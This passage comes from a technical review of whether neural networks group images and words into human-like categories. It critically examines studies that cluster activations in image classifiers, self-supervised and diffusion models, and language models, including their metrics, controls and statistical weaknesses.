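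The method trains an ordinary classifier. Then, for each class, it reduces the dimensions of the last-layer activations with UMAP and clusters them. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, so it requires less outside input than the procedure for CIFAR-10. Because k-means and similar algorithms often missed small clusters, it also tries finer divisions and discards those that look spurious. The table compares each known subclass with the cluster that best matched it. The last two columns give values that the method reached in 70 to 100% of training runs, depending on the row.

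| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass | Share of the subclass that lies in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare digit 8 among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |
| Men among blond people | 6% | 14% | 88% |

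The clusters contain most of each subclass, but often many other examples too. The cluster for blond men consisted mainly of blond women, although the proportion of men was more than twice that in the whole class. With features from BiT, a network trained beforehand on a much larger image collection, 93% of the images in the matching cluster showed men. On the other three datasets, however, the method as a whole worked better with the classifier's own features.

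Even impure clusters were useful. Sohoni and his co-authors trained a second classifier to do well on its worst cluster, and accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2% for the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for the faces. With the BiT clusters, worst-subclass accuracy for the faces reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% from training with the true subclass labels.

Several of these subclasses aren't narrower categories in the way that a beagle is a kind of dog. A land bird on water is defined partly by its background. In the skin images, the most obvious division was between benign lesions with and without a brightly coloured patch in the picture. The method also split the digit 7 into two writing styles in 60% of runs. A finer clustering can therefore follow any difference the network has learned, and it may or may not exactly match a narrower list of concepts.

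### Regions within a single picture

*Discovering Semantic Granularities in Images through Clustering of Pretrained Visual Representations* (Dai, 2026) applies the same approach within a single image. It clusters the image's positions, so its groups are regions, such as a head or a basin. The method combines features from three deep layers of EfficientNet-B0, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps only the main directions of variation. Hierarchical clustering then starts with every position separate and merges groups step by step, so stopping later gives coarser regions.

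Grouping one photograph's features into two clusters separates a child and a basin from the background. A third cluster separates the child from the basin, a fourth isolates the child's necktie, and a fifth isolates the head. Dai also proposes judging a network's features without labels by computing, for each number of clusters, the share of positions with a silhouette score above 0.7. The features look promising if this share is high on average and varies little as the number of clusters changes.

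The method's regions match hand-drawn outlines fairly well. On the VOC-2012 photographs, their average overlap with the outlines was 54.1% when the method set the number of clusters automatically and 56.3% when it used the true number. The best competing method in the comparison reached 65.2%. These scores also depend on how finely the annotators divided each scene. In a street scene where they had outlined only vehicles and people, the clustering scored poorly because it also found the billboards.

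The evidence that the network holds several levels at once is weaker. It comes mainly from example pictures, including about 100 that Dai inspected without a formal measure. The method also uses as many dimensions as clusters, so the coarse and fine regions don't come from exactly the same feature space. Because it clusters each picture separately, it can't show whether heads in different photographs would form a group.

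### Reporting several levels

The simplest improvement is to score each clustering against every available level of the labels and state the number of clusters. Researchers should choose the levels and the numbers of clusters in advance, or show all of them, because picking the combination with the highest ARI uses the labels to produce the result. If one level has to come first, the level at which people usually name things is a reasonable choice.

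ARI also combines two errors that purity and homogeneity keep apart: mixing classes and splitting them. Counts of pairs can do the same. One figure is the share of same-cluster pairs that also share a class, and the other is the share of same-class pairs that also share a cluster. For the 1,000 points and their ten classes:

| Clustering | ARI | Same-cluster pairs that share a class | Same-class pairs that share a cluster |
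|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, each with five whole classes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 clusters, each with half a class | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 10 equal clusters that mix the classes | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The first and last rows have the same ARI, but only the last describes a failure to group by category.

For claims about broad groups, the control with randomly invented groups of classes works for distances as well as probes. The control is easy to run on the six animals and four vehicles of CIFAR-10, because there are only 210 ways to choose four classes out of ten and a researcher can compute the distance ratio for all of them. If the real division has the highest ratio, the probability of that happening by chance is below 0.5%.

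Claims about narrow groups should be tested within each broad class, because otherwise the large distances between broad classes dominate the score. In experiments on artificial data, Yang and colleagues do this by dividing the mean squared distance between subclasses of the same broad class by the mean squared distance within a subclass. A ratio of 1 means that the layer has no narrow groups. In their data, the ratio grew with the number of units and with the difference between the subclasses, but weight decay had no effect on it.

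A study should also report how broad or narrow its training labels were. If a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten labels groups its training images into ten clusters, the labels are enough to explain the clusters. If a network trained on only five broader labels forms the same ten clusters, the finer divisions must come from the images.

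## Image categories the network was never given

Five labels still guided the training of the network that kept ten kinds of picture apart. Premise 3 is the broader claim that grouping extends to concepts that were never training labels. Self-supervised image networks are the cleanest test of this because they train on pictures alone. Supervised networks can also be tested on pictures and classes from outside their training set.

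### How two crops can lead to classes

A common kind of self-supervised training makes two altered copies of each photograph, usually random crops with changed colours, and teaches the network to give both copies similar activations. The task never tells the network that two photographs both show dogs. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, mostly study a version called VICReg, whose loss has three parts:

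L = λs + μv + νc.

Here, s is the mean squared distance between the activations of the two copies. The term v penalises any coordinate that varies too little across a batch of images, and c penalises correlations between coordinates. Together, v and c make up the *regularisation*. Without them, the network could minimise the loss by giving every image the same activations.

On its own, this loss does not reward grouping images by class. Suppose a layer with two units places four photographs, two of dogs and two of lorries, at different corners of a square, (±1, ±1), with all copies of a photograph at the same corner. Then s is zero, and the two coordinates vary equally and are uncorrelated. This is true whichever photograph is at which corner, so the loss is the same whether the dogs are 2 apart along one side or 2.83 apart at opposite corners.

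Crops that look alike break the tie. Suppose one in ten copies of each dog photograph shows only brown fur, and these copies look the same for both dogs. The network computes its activations from the pixels alone, so it must put all the fur crops at one point, say halfway between the dogs. The mean squared distance between two copies of the same dog is then 0.18 if the dogs share a side of the square and 0.36 if they are at opposite corners, so the loss is lower when the dogs are side by side.

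Real crops are rarely identical, but networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations, so near matches should have much the same effect. Links can also form chains. One photograph may resemble a second in its fur, and the second may resemble a third in its ears, even if the first and third have no similar crops.

The changes determine which photographs have copies in common. Ben-Shaul and his co-authors crop each copy to between 8% and 100% of the picture's area, alter the colours of 80% of copies, turn 20% grey, and flip or blur half of them. These changes can make a crop of brown fur match one of black fur, which helps the network group dogs together. But crops of grass can link a photograph of a dog to one of a footballer. For flower species that differ mainly in colour, the same changes would make the classes harder to tell apart. A network that ignores left-right flips would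 confuse the letters b and d.

Whoever picks the changes is therefore judging which differences between pictures don't matter. Ben-Shaul and his co-authors kept the changes fixed, so their experiments don't measure how much the groups depend on that choice.

### Single photographs first, classes later

Their main experiments trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 passes through the data. To measure grouping by photograph, they made 100 altered copies of each of 500 images and treated each image's copies as a class. By the end of training, nearly all copies were nearest to the mean for their own photograph. For the 100 real classes, 41% of training images were nearest to the mean of their own class, compared with 1% by chance.

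Grouping by photograph improved mostly early in training, while grouping by class kept improving throughout. After 100 passes, the nearest-mean rule was already at least 90% as accurate as a linear probe at telling photographs apart. By the end of training, it was only about 75% as accurate as the probe at telling classes apart, so some class information could be read with a flat boundary but not from distances to the class means.

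Any flexible feature space might match some set of classes, so Ben-Shaul and colleagues compared the real classes with arbitrary ones. As labels, they used the outputs of a ResNet-18 at different stages of supervised training, which are consistent but arbitrary at first and follow the real classes by the end. The self-supervised network's activations matched the meaningful labels much better, and this advantage grew as that network trained because the real classes moved further apart relative to the arbitrary ones. Their relative spread hardly changed, which differs from neural collapse, where classes shrink.

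Ben-Shaul and his co-authors credit the regularisation with producing the class groups. During most of training, s barely improved, while the regularisation loss fell and the probe's accuracy rose. Reducing the weight μ from 25 to 5 also made the probe much less accurate, and raising it to 100 did no harm. But in the example of the square, the regularisation loss was the same whichever photographs were neighbours. More plausibly, the regularisation forces the photographs to spread out, and similar crops and the network's own tendencies then determine which of them stay close. Ben-Shaul and his co-authors say they can't explain how the regularisation produces classes.

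On test images, the nearest-mean rule was slightly more accurate for the self-supervised network than for a supervised network trained on unaltered pictures. Training the supervised network on altered pictures raised its test accuracy considerably, so the comparison partly reflects the benefit of training on altered pictures.

### Clustering as part of the training

Some methods reward clusters directly. Wang, Huang and Liang (2024), in *SiamMM*, repeatedly cluster the pictures' activations during training and pull each one towards its nearest cluster centres. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also feeds information about the network's clusters back into the training loss. With such methods, a single cluster can end up containing every picture. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, show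 that a common remedy, centring the outputs over each batch, follows from a constraint on the "teacher", the network that supplies the training targets.

Wang and her co-authors trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels and measured how well its clusters matched ImageNet's classes. They used *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which corrects mutual information for chance and is 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. With 25,000 clusters, their method, SiamMM, scored 0.60, and five earlier methods scored between 0.28 and 0.53. A score of 1 is impossible here because there are 25 clusters for every class. Pure clusters of equal size would score about 0.71 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

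With 1,000 clusters, each named after its most frequent class, SiamMM gave 56.3% of the images the right name. SimCLR, an older method that pushes the activations of different photographs apart, got 33.3% right. A linear probe trained with labels reached 73.2% on SiamMM's activations, so the classes were again easier to separate with labels than to find by clustering.

SiamMM also merges clusters as it trains. Whether it started with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 clusters, it ended with roughly 1,000, close to the number of ImageNet classes. The final number depends on a threshold, however, which weakens it as independent evidence for the classes. Two clusters merge when the distance between their centres is more than 1.2 standard deviations below the average. The researchers chose 1.2 because it gave a "promising merging curve" and recommend adjusting it for other data. Two smaller versions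 of ImageNet, with 100 and 200 classes, gave similar results, which strengthens the evidence a little.

### Pictures unlike the training set

All these networks were tested on the kind of picture they had trained on. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) clustered the activations of networks trained only on ImageNet for 26 datasets, most of them new to the networks. The study compared supervised training with four self-supervised methods. Three of these, MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg, train on altered copies of pictures. The fourth, MAE, hides large parts of a picture and reconstructs the missing pixels.

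They averaged the AMI over six clustering procedures, whose settings they had tuned only on ImageNet. The table gives AMI in percentage points and leaves out MAE, which did poorly before fine-tuning.

| Test pictures | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures of ImageNet classes | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| The same classes as sketches, artworks or altered photographs | −7.5 | +8.1 |
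| Similar pictures with new classes, such as indoor scenes | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Narrow classes, such as bird species and car models | no significant difference | no significant change |
| Very different pictures, such as satellite images and house numbers | +4.1 | −5.8 |

The third row supports premise 3 for supervised networks. Training on ImageNet's labels improved the grouping of other classes when the pictures were similar to ImageNet's, but worsened it when they were very different. Fine-tuning then removed the self-supervised networks' advantage and left them slightly behind the supervised ones.

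A network with a low score may still group the pictures, but by features other than their labels. The house-number photographs are labelled by their central digit, but the clusters seemed to follow the digits' colour and font when Lowe and colleagues inspected them by eye. The grouping by colour also suggests that training with altered colours doesn't make a network ignore colour completely.

Here too, how well the clusters match human categories depends on how broad those categories are. For photographs of plants and animals, the clusters explained much of the division into kingdoms, phyla and classes, but at most 10% of the information in the species labels.

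Backgrounds affected the groups as one would expect from the similar crops. Some versions of the ImageNet-9 test set contain objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs. When the new background came from a random picture instead of one of the same class, AMI fell from 71% to 60% for the supervised ResNet-50 and from 58% to 40% for VICReg. VICReg is trained to recognise the whole picture, including background such as grass. A vision transformer trained with DINO had a smaller drop than VICReg, from 73% to 61%, perhaps because it had learned to attend to the object in the foreground.

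Almost all the clustering took place after UMAP reduced the activations to fewer dimensions, because this gave the best results. The scores therefore show that neighbourhoods in these feature spaces carry class information, but the scores are weaker evidence about distances in the original layer.

This kind of test is hard to repeat with larger networks. Lowe and his co-authors left out DINOv2, a stronger successor to DINO, because its 142 million training images overlap in subject with all the commonly used test sets. Such a network may group flowers well because its training images included many similar flowers.

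### SEMASIA's 1,697 networks

*SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection that covers many of these newer networks. It publishes the activations of 1,697 pretrained image models on eight datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet, Oxford Flowers and the celebrity faces of CelebA. The models include convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two, some trained with supervision and others without. The activations come from the last layer before the part that computes the model's answer.

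The paper uses this collection to ask how training choices change a feature space. It pairs networks that differ in one respect and fits

y = α + β · treated + architecture effect + dataset effect,

where y is one of fourteen measurements and "treated" is 1 for one network of the pair and 0 for the other. The coefficient β is the average effect of the difference. One of the measurements, the *effective rank*, is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value, a measure of how far the points extend in one direction. If they extend equally in k directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is k.

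| Difference between the paired networks | Spread | Effective rank | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet21k instead of the standard ImageNet | wider | higher | worse |
| ImageNet21k training followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet, against no fine-tuning | narrower | lower | no clear change |
| ImageNet21k first and then ImageNet, against ImageNet alone | wider | higher | no clear change |
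| Altered training pictures (augmentation) | wider | no increase | better |
| Larger network of the same family | wider | higher | better |

The regressions cover only CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Oxford Flowers, with 224 observations for augmentation and 7,260 for network size. The paper attributes the worse probes in the first row to a mismatch between the larger collection and the test classes. The effect of augmentation may be partly due to regularisation, since the treated network in the paper's example used both.

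None of the fourteen measurements compares clusters with labels, so the regressions provide little evidence about grouping. For example, doubling every activation would quadruple the total variance but leave every distance ratio and nearest neighbour unchanged. The probe results are more relevant, although they only concern flat boundaries.

Pandolfo and colleagues claim that concepts form compact clusters around prototypes, consistently across models and datasets. Most of their evidence is t-SNE and UMAP plots of one network, AIMv2. In one plot, the images separate first by dataset, but flowers from CIFAR-100 lie near those from Oxford Flowers, and vehicles and large mammals from several datasets also share regions. Other plots show cats apart from dogs and bears, ships ordered by size, and sandals divided by whether they have heels.

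Gaps in such plots are weak evidence, and one network can't show that the grouping is consistent across all 1,697. AIMv2 is also a doubtful example of training without categories. Its developers call its pre-training multimodal, so text that accompanied the pictures may have named many of these concepts. Because SEMASIA stores only one layer of each finished network, it can't show which layer the groups formed in, or when in training. But it has the activations needed for a better test, which would be to compute neighbour agreement, or the ARI with several levels of labels, for all the networks.

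### Clusters that follow the gist of a scene

Diffusion models generate images using denoisers, networks that remove random noise from pictures. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a denoiser with about 13 million parameters on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide. It had no labels, and it was not trained to represent altered copies of a picture similarly. The researchers represented each picture by the average activation of each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block, then grouped the pictures with k-means.

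The clusters look orderly, but they often don't match the classes. One contains circular objects of many kinds, another athletes and dogs on grass, and a third various sea creatures against blue water. Dogs group by pose, not breed, and cars by the direction they face. Kadkhodaie and her co-authors call what the images in a cluster share "the gist of the scene".

They report that the centres of their clusters are at least two standard deviations apart, while ImageNet classes overlap more. This comparison favours the clusters, because k-means is designed to produce compact ones. Cutting a line of evenly spread points in half gives two "clusters" with no gap between them, yet their centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart.

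In a more convincing test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues started k-means from the centres of the ImageNet classes. The algorithm moved away from them and again grouped the pictures by gist, so the classes are not the most compact way to divide this feature space. They could still be long or scattered groups that k-means can't find. The researchers don't report a score such as the ARI for the partial match.

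The denoiser also has channels that relate to categories. Some respond mainly to dog faces, and others to a bird on a branch. The pictures closest to a butterfly picture in the feature space also showed butterflies, but those closest to a picture of a tray of food showed collections of similar objects, whatever the objects were. A network can evidently detect dog faces even if they don't dominate the distances between pictures.

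### Groups in the data or in the method

Class-like groups may appear in a self-supervised network because the training pictures already fall into these groups, or because the method's designers introduced them through their choice of the task, the changes made to the pictures and the architecture.

ImageNet favors the first explanation. As Wang and colleagues point out, its makers collected the pictures to fit a hierarchy of labels. Removing the labels before training does not change which pictures were chosen. The dataset still contains around a thousand kinds of picture in similar numbers, and more than a tenth of those kinds are dog breeds. A random sample of people's photographs would probably have less obvious divisions.

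But the groups are not simply there in the pixels. When Lowe and colleagues clustered raw pixels, or the activations of untrained networks, the match with the labels was negligible on all their datasets. Training has to bring the groups out, and different training tasks bring out different ones. On nine broad ImageNet classes, vision transformers of the same size, trained on the same photographs, had these scores:

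| Training | AMI with the nine classes |
|---|---|
| DINO | 72% |
| MoCo-v3 | 62% |
| ImageNet labels | 61% |
| MAE | 38% or 44%, depending on which activations represent the picture |
| MAE, then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels | 66% |

MAE scored lower than DINO, which suggests that the pictures alone don't determine the groups. A smaller experiment in *SEMASIA* supports this. It trained the same kind of convolutional encoder twice, once to classify pictures and once to compress and reconstruct them. The classifier's t-SNE plots showed clear groups, including animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The reconstruction encoder's plots showed much weaker grouping overall, with only modest grouping of digits and clothes. This evidence also comes from plots, but the overlap in them is fairly reliable.

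Even networks trained to classify can group the same pictures differently. Pandolfo and his co-authors compared two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one on ImageNet21k, by clustering the CIFAR-10 pictures in each one's feature space and pairing the clusters that shared the most pictures. Four of the five pairs made sense. The fifth matched aircraft and ships with small animals, because the ImageNet21k network had spread the vehicles over several clusters.

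These comparisons suggest that both the data and the training task shape the groups. A collection of photographs can be divided by object, background, pose or colour, and all of these divisions exist in the data. The training task determines which division most affects the distances between images. Methods that use altered copies of pictures come closest to human classes, and people designed the alterations to change a picture without changing what it shows.

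A direct test would be to train one architecture several times on the same photographs and vary only the changes made to them, for example by leaving the colours alone or cropping less. If the groups shifted from objects towards colours or scenes, the changes would account for much of the match with human classes. Repeating the experiment on photographs not collected by class would show how much of the match came from the choice of photographs.

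## Groups in language models

Language models train on text without category labels, so they provide another test of premise 3. The test is less clean than with photographs, because the text itself names the categories, in sentences such as "a robin is a bird".

### What counts as a point

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate vector for each token at every layer. Researchers commonly use one of four vectors as the point for a word or a text:

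- The *static embedding* is the fixed vector that the model looks up for a token before its first layer. "Bat" has the same one in a sentence about caves as in a sentence about baseball.
- The vector of a word in context comes from a later layer, after the model has combined the word with the text around it.
- A sentence average is the mean of the vectors of all its tokens.
- The vector of the last token in a prompt is the one from which a chatbot predicts what comes next. In models that process text from left to right, only this vector can draw on the whole prompt.

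*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The study used three Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 1,000 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. Similarities between the final-layer vectors of single words had a rank correlation of at most 0.25 with the human ratings.

In their other method, they looked for units that respond to a concept. For "cat", they took 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, and selected every unit whose activation helped tell the two sets apart. They measured the similarity of two concepts as the number of units selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. This gave correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, close to the 0.84 between human raters.

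The two methods also start from different amounts of text, one from a single word and the other from hundreds of sentences. Another language model wrote those sentences, and a story about a cat may well mention a dog, so some of the overlap between "cat" and "dog" could come from shared vocabulary. Counting the words in the same sentences would show how much.

The selected units also reflected broader categories. In the largest model, 42% of the units shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also responded to "animal". Across ten such domains, the figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports, compared with less than 15% in the controls.

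### 1,049 words from psychology

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues make the broadest comparison with human categories. They digitised three 1970s studies in which people judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit categories such as "bird" or "furniture". The combined list has 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some were *encoders* such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a token. Most were *decoders* such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which use only the text before it. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, served as a baseline. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the test requires access to a model's internal vectors.

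For each item, Shani and her co-authors took the static embedding and the vectors at every layer for a sentence such as "This is a robin," averaging the vectors when the item had several tokens. They ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories and measured how well the clusters matched those categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI). AMI averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models.

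Picking the best layer uses the human categories, which raises the 0.55 a little. A bigger problem is that the static average of 0.45 can't come from the scores the appendix lists for each model and study, none of which reaches 0.30. BERT-large has 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three studies, and Llama 3.1 70B has at most 0.03. The same table contains negative values of normalised mutual information, which are impossible under the usual definition. For most models, the clusters plausibly match human categories better than chance, but the size of the match is uncertain until somebody recomputes it.

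Shani and colleagues also asked whether the models capture typicality. They computed the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2:

| Model and vectors | 1973 study, 48 items | 1975 study, 552 items | 1978 study, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
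| BERT-large, layer with the best clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, layer with the best clusters | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

They conclude that language models reproduce the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure, and that the layers that best separate the categories are worse at ranking the members within each one.

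The method may exaggerate this failure, because each correlation seems to pool all the categories in a study. For the 1975 study, the tables mark 0.084 as significant and 0.082 as not significant, which matches the threshold for a single correlation over all 552 items. Suppose a model ranks the members perfectly within each of ten equally large categories, but every fruit is closer to the word "fruit" than any vehicle is to "vehicle", and so on. The correlation is then 1 within every category but only about 0.1 over the pooled items. Real models are unlikely to be that extreme, and Word2Vec reached 0.35 on the 1975 items, but calculating a separate correlation for each category would be a fairer test.

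It is also unclear which similarity the tables contain. According to their captions, it is the similarity between an item and the centre of its category, instead of the category name. The two can differ a lot, because people use "bird" in different kinds of sentences from "robin" or "sparrow", so "bird" need not lie near the centre of the words for birds. The captions also define higher human scores as less typical. If the printed numbers used that scale, a positive correlation would be evidence against typicality, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

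Their best-known claim is that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. It rests on the score

L = I(X;C) + β · (mean squared distance of items from their cluster's centre).

I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For ten clusters of equal size, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With β = 1, the k-means clusters had lower (better) scores than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

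This was almost inevitable, because k-means minimises the second term of L, while the human categories came from people who had never seen the model's vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about how efficiently people store concepts. Among 13 models, L was also not significantly correlated with scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam (correlation −0.20). In *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, Conklin et al. (2026) found that a model's closeness to optimal compression predicts its benchmark results, but they used a different measure of compression.

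The clusters form early in training. Across 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, the AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that it improved slowly, while the best-matching layer moved from 29 to 23.

### Categories as geometric shapes

Clustering treats each word as a point and looks for groups of nearby points. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead study what shape a category has. They work with the *unembedding*, the last matrix of a language model, which holds one vector per token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the current activations, much as an image classifier scores its classes.

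In their account, a concept such as "mammal" has its own vector, and a set of concepts is the *convex hull* of its members' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, this shape is a tetrahedron. In general it is a *simplex*, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions. The poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (2024) gives the condition for this, which is that for any probabilities one picks for the members, some vector must make the model produce them.

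The direction for a broad concept is perpendicular, in a sense that Park and co-authors define, to the difference between narrower concepts within it. For example, the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird", so moving from "mammal" to "bird" doesn't make the output any less about animals. They checked this on 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, and a later version of the paper added LLaMA-3.

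*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that these shapes tell us much about concepts. It reports that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

Simple geometry supports the objection. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, so in a space with thousands of dimensions practically any four words do. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02. A convex hull is also convex by definition, so this account can't be evidence for Gärdenfors's thesis that natural concepts occupy convex regions. And the corners of a simplex can be well separated even if the words under each corner don't form a compact group.

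Two papers from 2026 keep the hierarchy but change the explanation or the method. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier method handles only single-token concepts, so it can't express, for instance, that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The paper instead uses the intermediate layers, where longer names also have vectors.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another in text. "Robin" and "sparrow" both occur near "nest", and all animal words share some neighbours that tool words lack. The paper predicts that the first principal components of Word2Vec vectors separate broad branches of WordNet and later components separate finer ones. It finds this pattern in Word2Vec and also in large language models, without exact right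 angles.

This would explain why Word2Vec did so well on the psychologists' lists. It also means that a model doesn't have to be large to match human categories well, since much of the grouping is already in the statistics of the text.

### Contexts grouped by the next word

A language model has something like class labels during training, because each context has a correct next token. The contexts that precede "dog" form one class, and those that precede "the" form another. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) asked whether these classes undergo neural collapse, as the training classes of an image classifier do.

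Full collapse is impossible in these models. They were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with 29,233 different tokens. An even arrangement of that many class means would need 29,232 dimensions, but the models had between 64 and 1,024 activations in the last layer. Many contexts also have more than one correct continuation. More than half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these. The model gives these words the same vector whichever token follows, and that vector can't lie at the means of two classes at once.

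Even so, the 230 models showed part of this pattern. In larger models and after more training, the spread within classes shrank relative to the distances between them, and the model's choice of next token more often matched the class with the nearest mean. The class means spread out more evenly over a sphere, although they didn't line up with the weight vectors as they do in image classifiers. The angles between the means became more uneven in larger models, which would allow related tokens to be closer together than unrelated ones.

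Models with less spread within classes tended to predict new text better. To check that this wasn't just an effect of model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest mean accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss, and spread within classes accounted for 19%.

Collapse by next token is indirectly relevant to human concepts. The contexts before "dog" may have something in common, but those before "the" can be about almost any topic. A language model could therefore collapse perfectly by next token and still have sentences about dogs scattered throughout its last layer.

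### Exam questions by subject and by answer

The distinction between topic and next token also appears across the layers of larger models. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) applied the density-peak method from the ResNet152 study to 9,181 exam questions from MMLU. The questions cover 57 subjects, and each has four answer choices, labelled A to D. Each data point was the vector of a prompt's last token.

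They compared three conditions. In the first, the model received only the question. In *few-shot prompting*, up to five solved examples preceded it. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar questions and again gave it no examples. The clusters matched the subjects best near the input, and the answers best in the second half of the network:

| Highest ARI | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
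|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, no examples | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | below 0.18 |
| Subjects, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answers, five examples | below 0.05 | about 0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answers, after fine-tuning | about 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With five examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had 77 peaks at layer 4, and 75 of them drew more than 80% of their points from one subject. Peaks for related subjects lay near each other, such as medicine and biology, philosophy and jurisprudence, and physics and chemistry. Halfway through the network's 32 layers, the number of peaks fell from 60–70 to 10–20. Image classifiers show nearly the reverse order, since ResNet152 had no peaks for single classes until its last ten layers.

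The score of 0.82 probably overstates how well the model recognises subjects. The pool of solved examples contains only five per subject. If the examples in a prompt come from the same subject as the question, as is usual for this exam, all prompts about anatomy contain the same five solved questions in varying order. Most of their text is then identical, and counting words might group them just as well. The score also rose with each added example and peaked early in the network, which fits this explanation. The score of 0.25 without examples is better evidence of grouping by subject, though questions on one subject share vocabulary too. Related fields also lay close together without examples, so the arrangement of subjects doesn't depend on them.

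The scores for answers are low, but close to the maximum that the models' accuracy allows. The labels are the correct letters, while the late layers prepare the letter that the model will give. If four clusters followed the model's answers exactly, and its errors were spread evenly over the wrong letters, the ARI would be about ((4p − 1)/3)², where p is the share of correct answers. The fine-tuned models answered 65%, 78.5% and 62% of the questions correctly, which gives limits of 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24, compared with measured scores of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20.

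After fine-tuning, the second half of these networks groups questions mainly by the letter of the answer. A question about arteries and one about contract law are grouped together because the answer to both is C. This grouping suits the task but is not a human category. Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changed these later layers and left the groups by subject largely unchanged.

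### From cats and cars to hostile tweets

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (September 2026) ran similar tests on image classifiers and language models in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* They argue that a network separates concepts about as well as people do, and that the separation weakens when the concepts are unfamiliar or disputed.

The image half of the study uses ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet, and 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars. In the last hidden layer, pictures of the same kind were closer to each other than to pictures of other kinds, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. The researchers also averaged the activations for each kind and scaled them to add up to 1, calling the result a blueprint. For a picture with scaled activations P and a blueprint Q, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when P and Q are identical.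 Cats, dogs and cars each had the lowest divergence from their own blueprint.

They then tried two kinds of picture that have no ImageNet class, rangoli (a South Asian art of floral and geometric patterns) and microscope images. Both diverged much more from their own blueprints. The classifiers' predictions were also more scattered, with the five most frequent labels covering 37 to 63% of these pictures, compared with 89 to 99% for the familiar kinds.

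In a further test, Turkish roads diverged more from a blueprint of Indian roads than other Indian roads did. But standing cats fitted a blueprint of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did.

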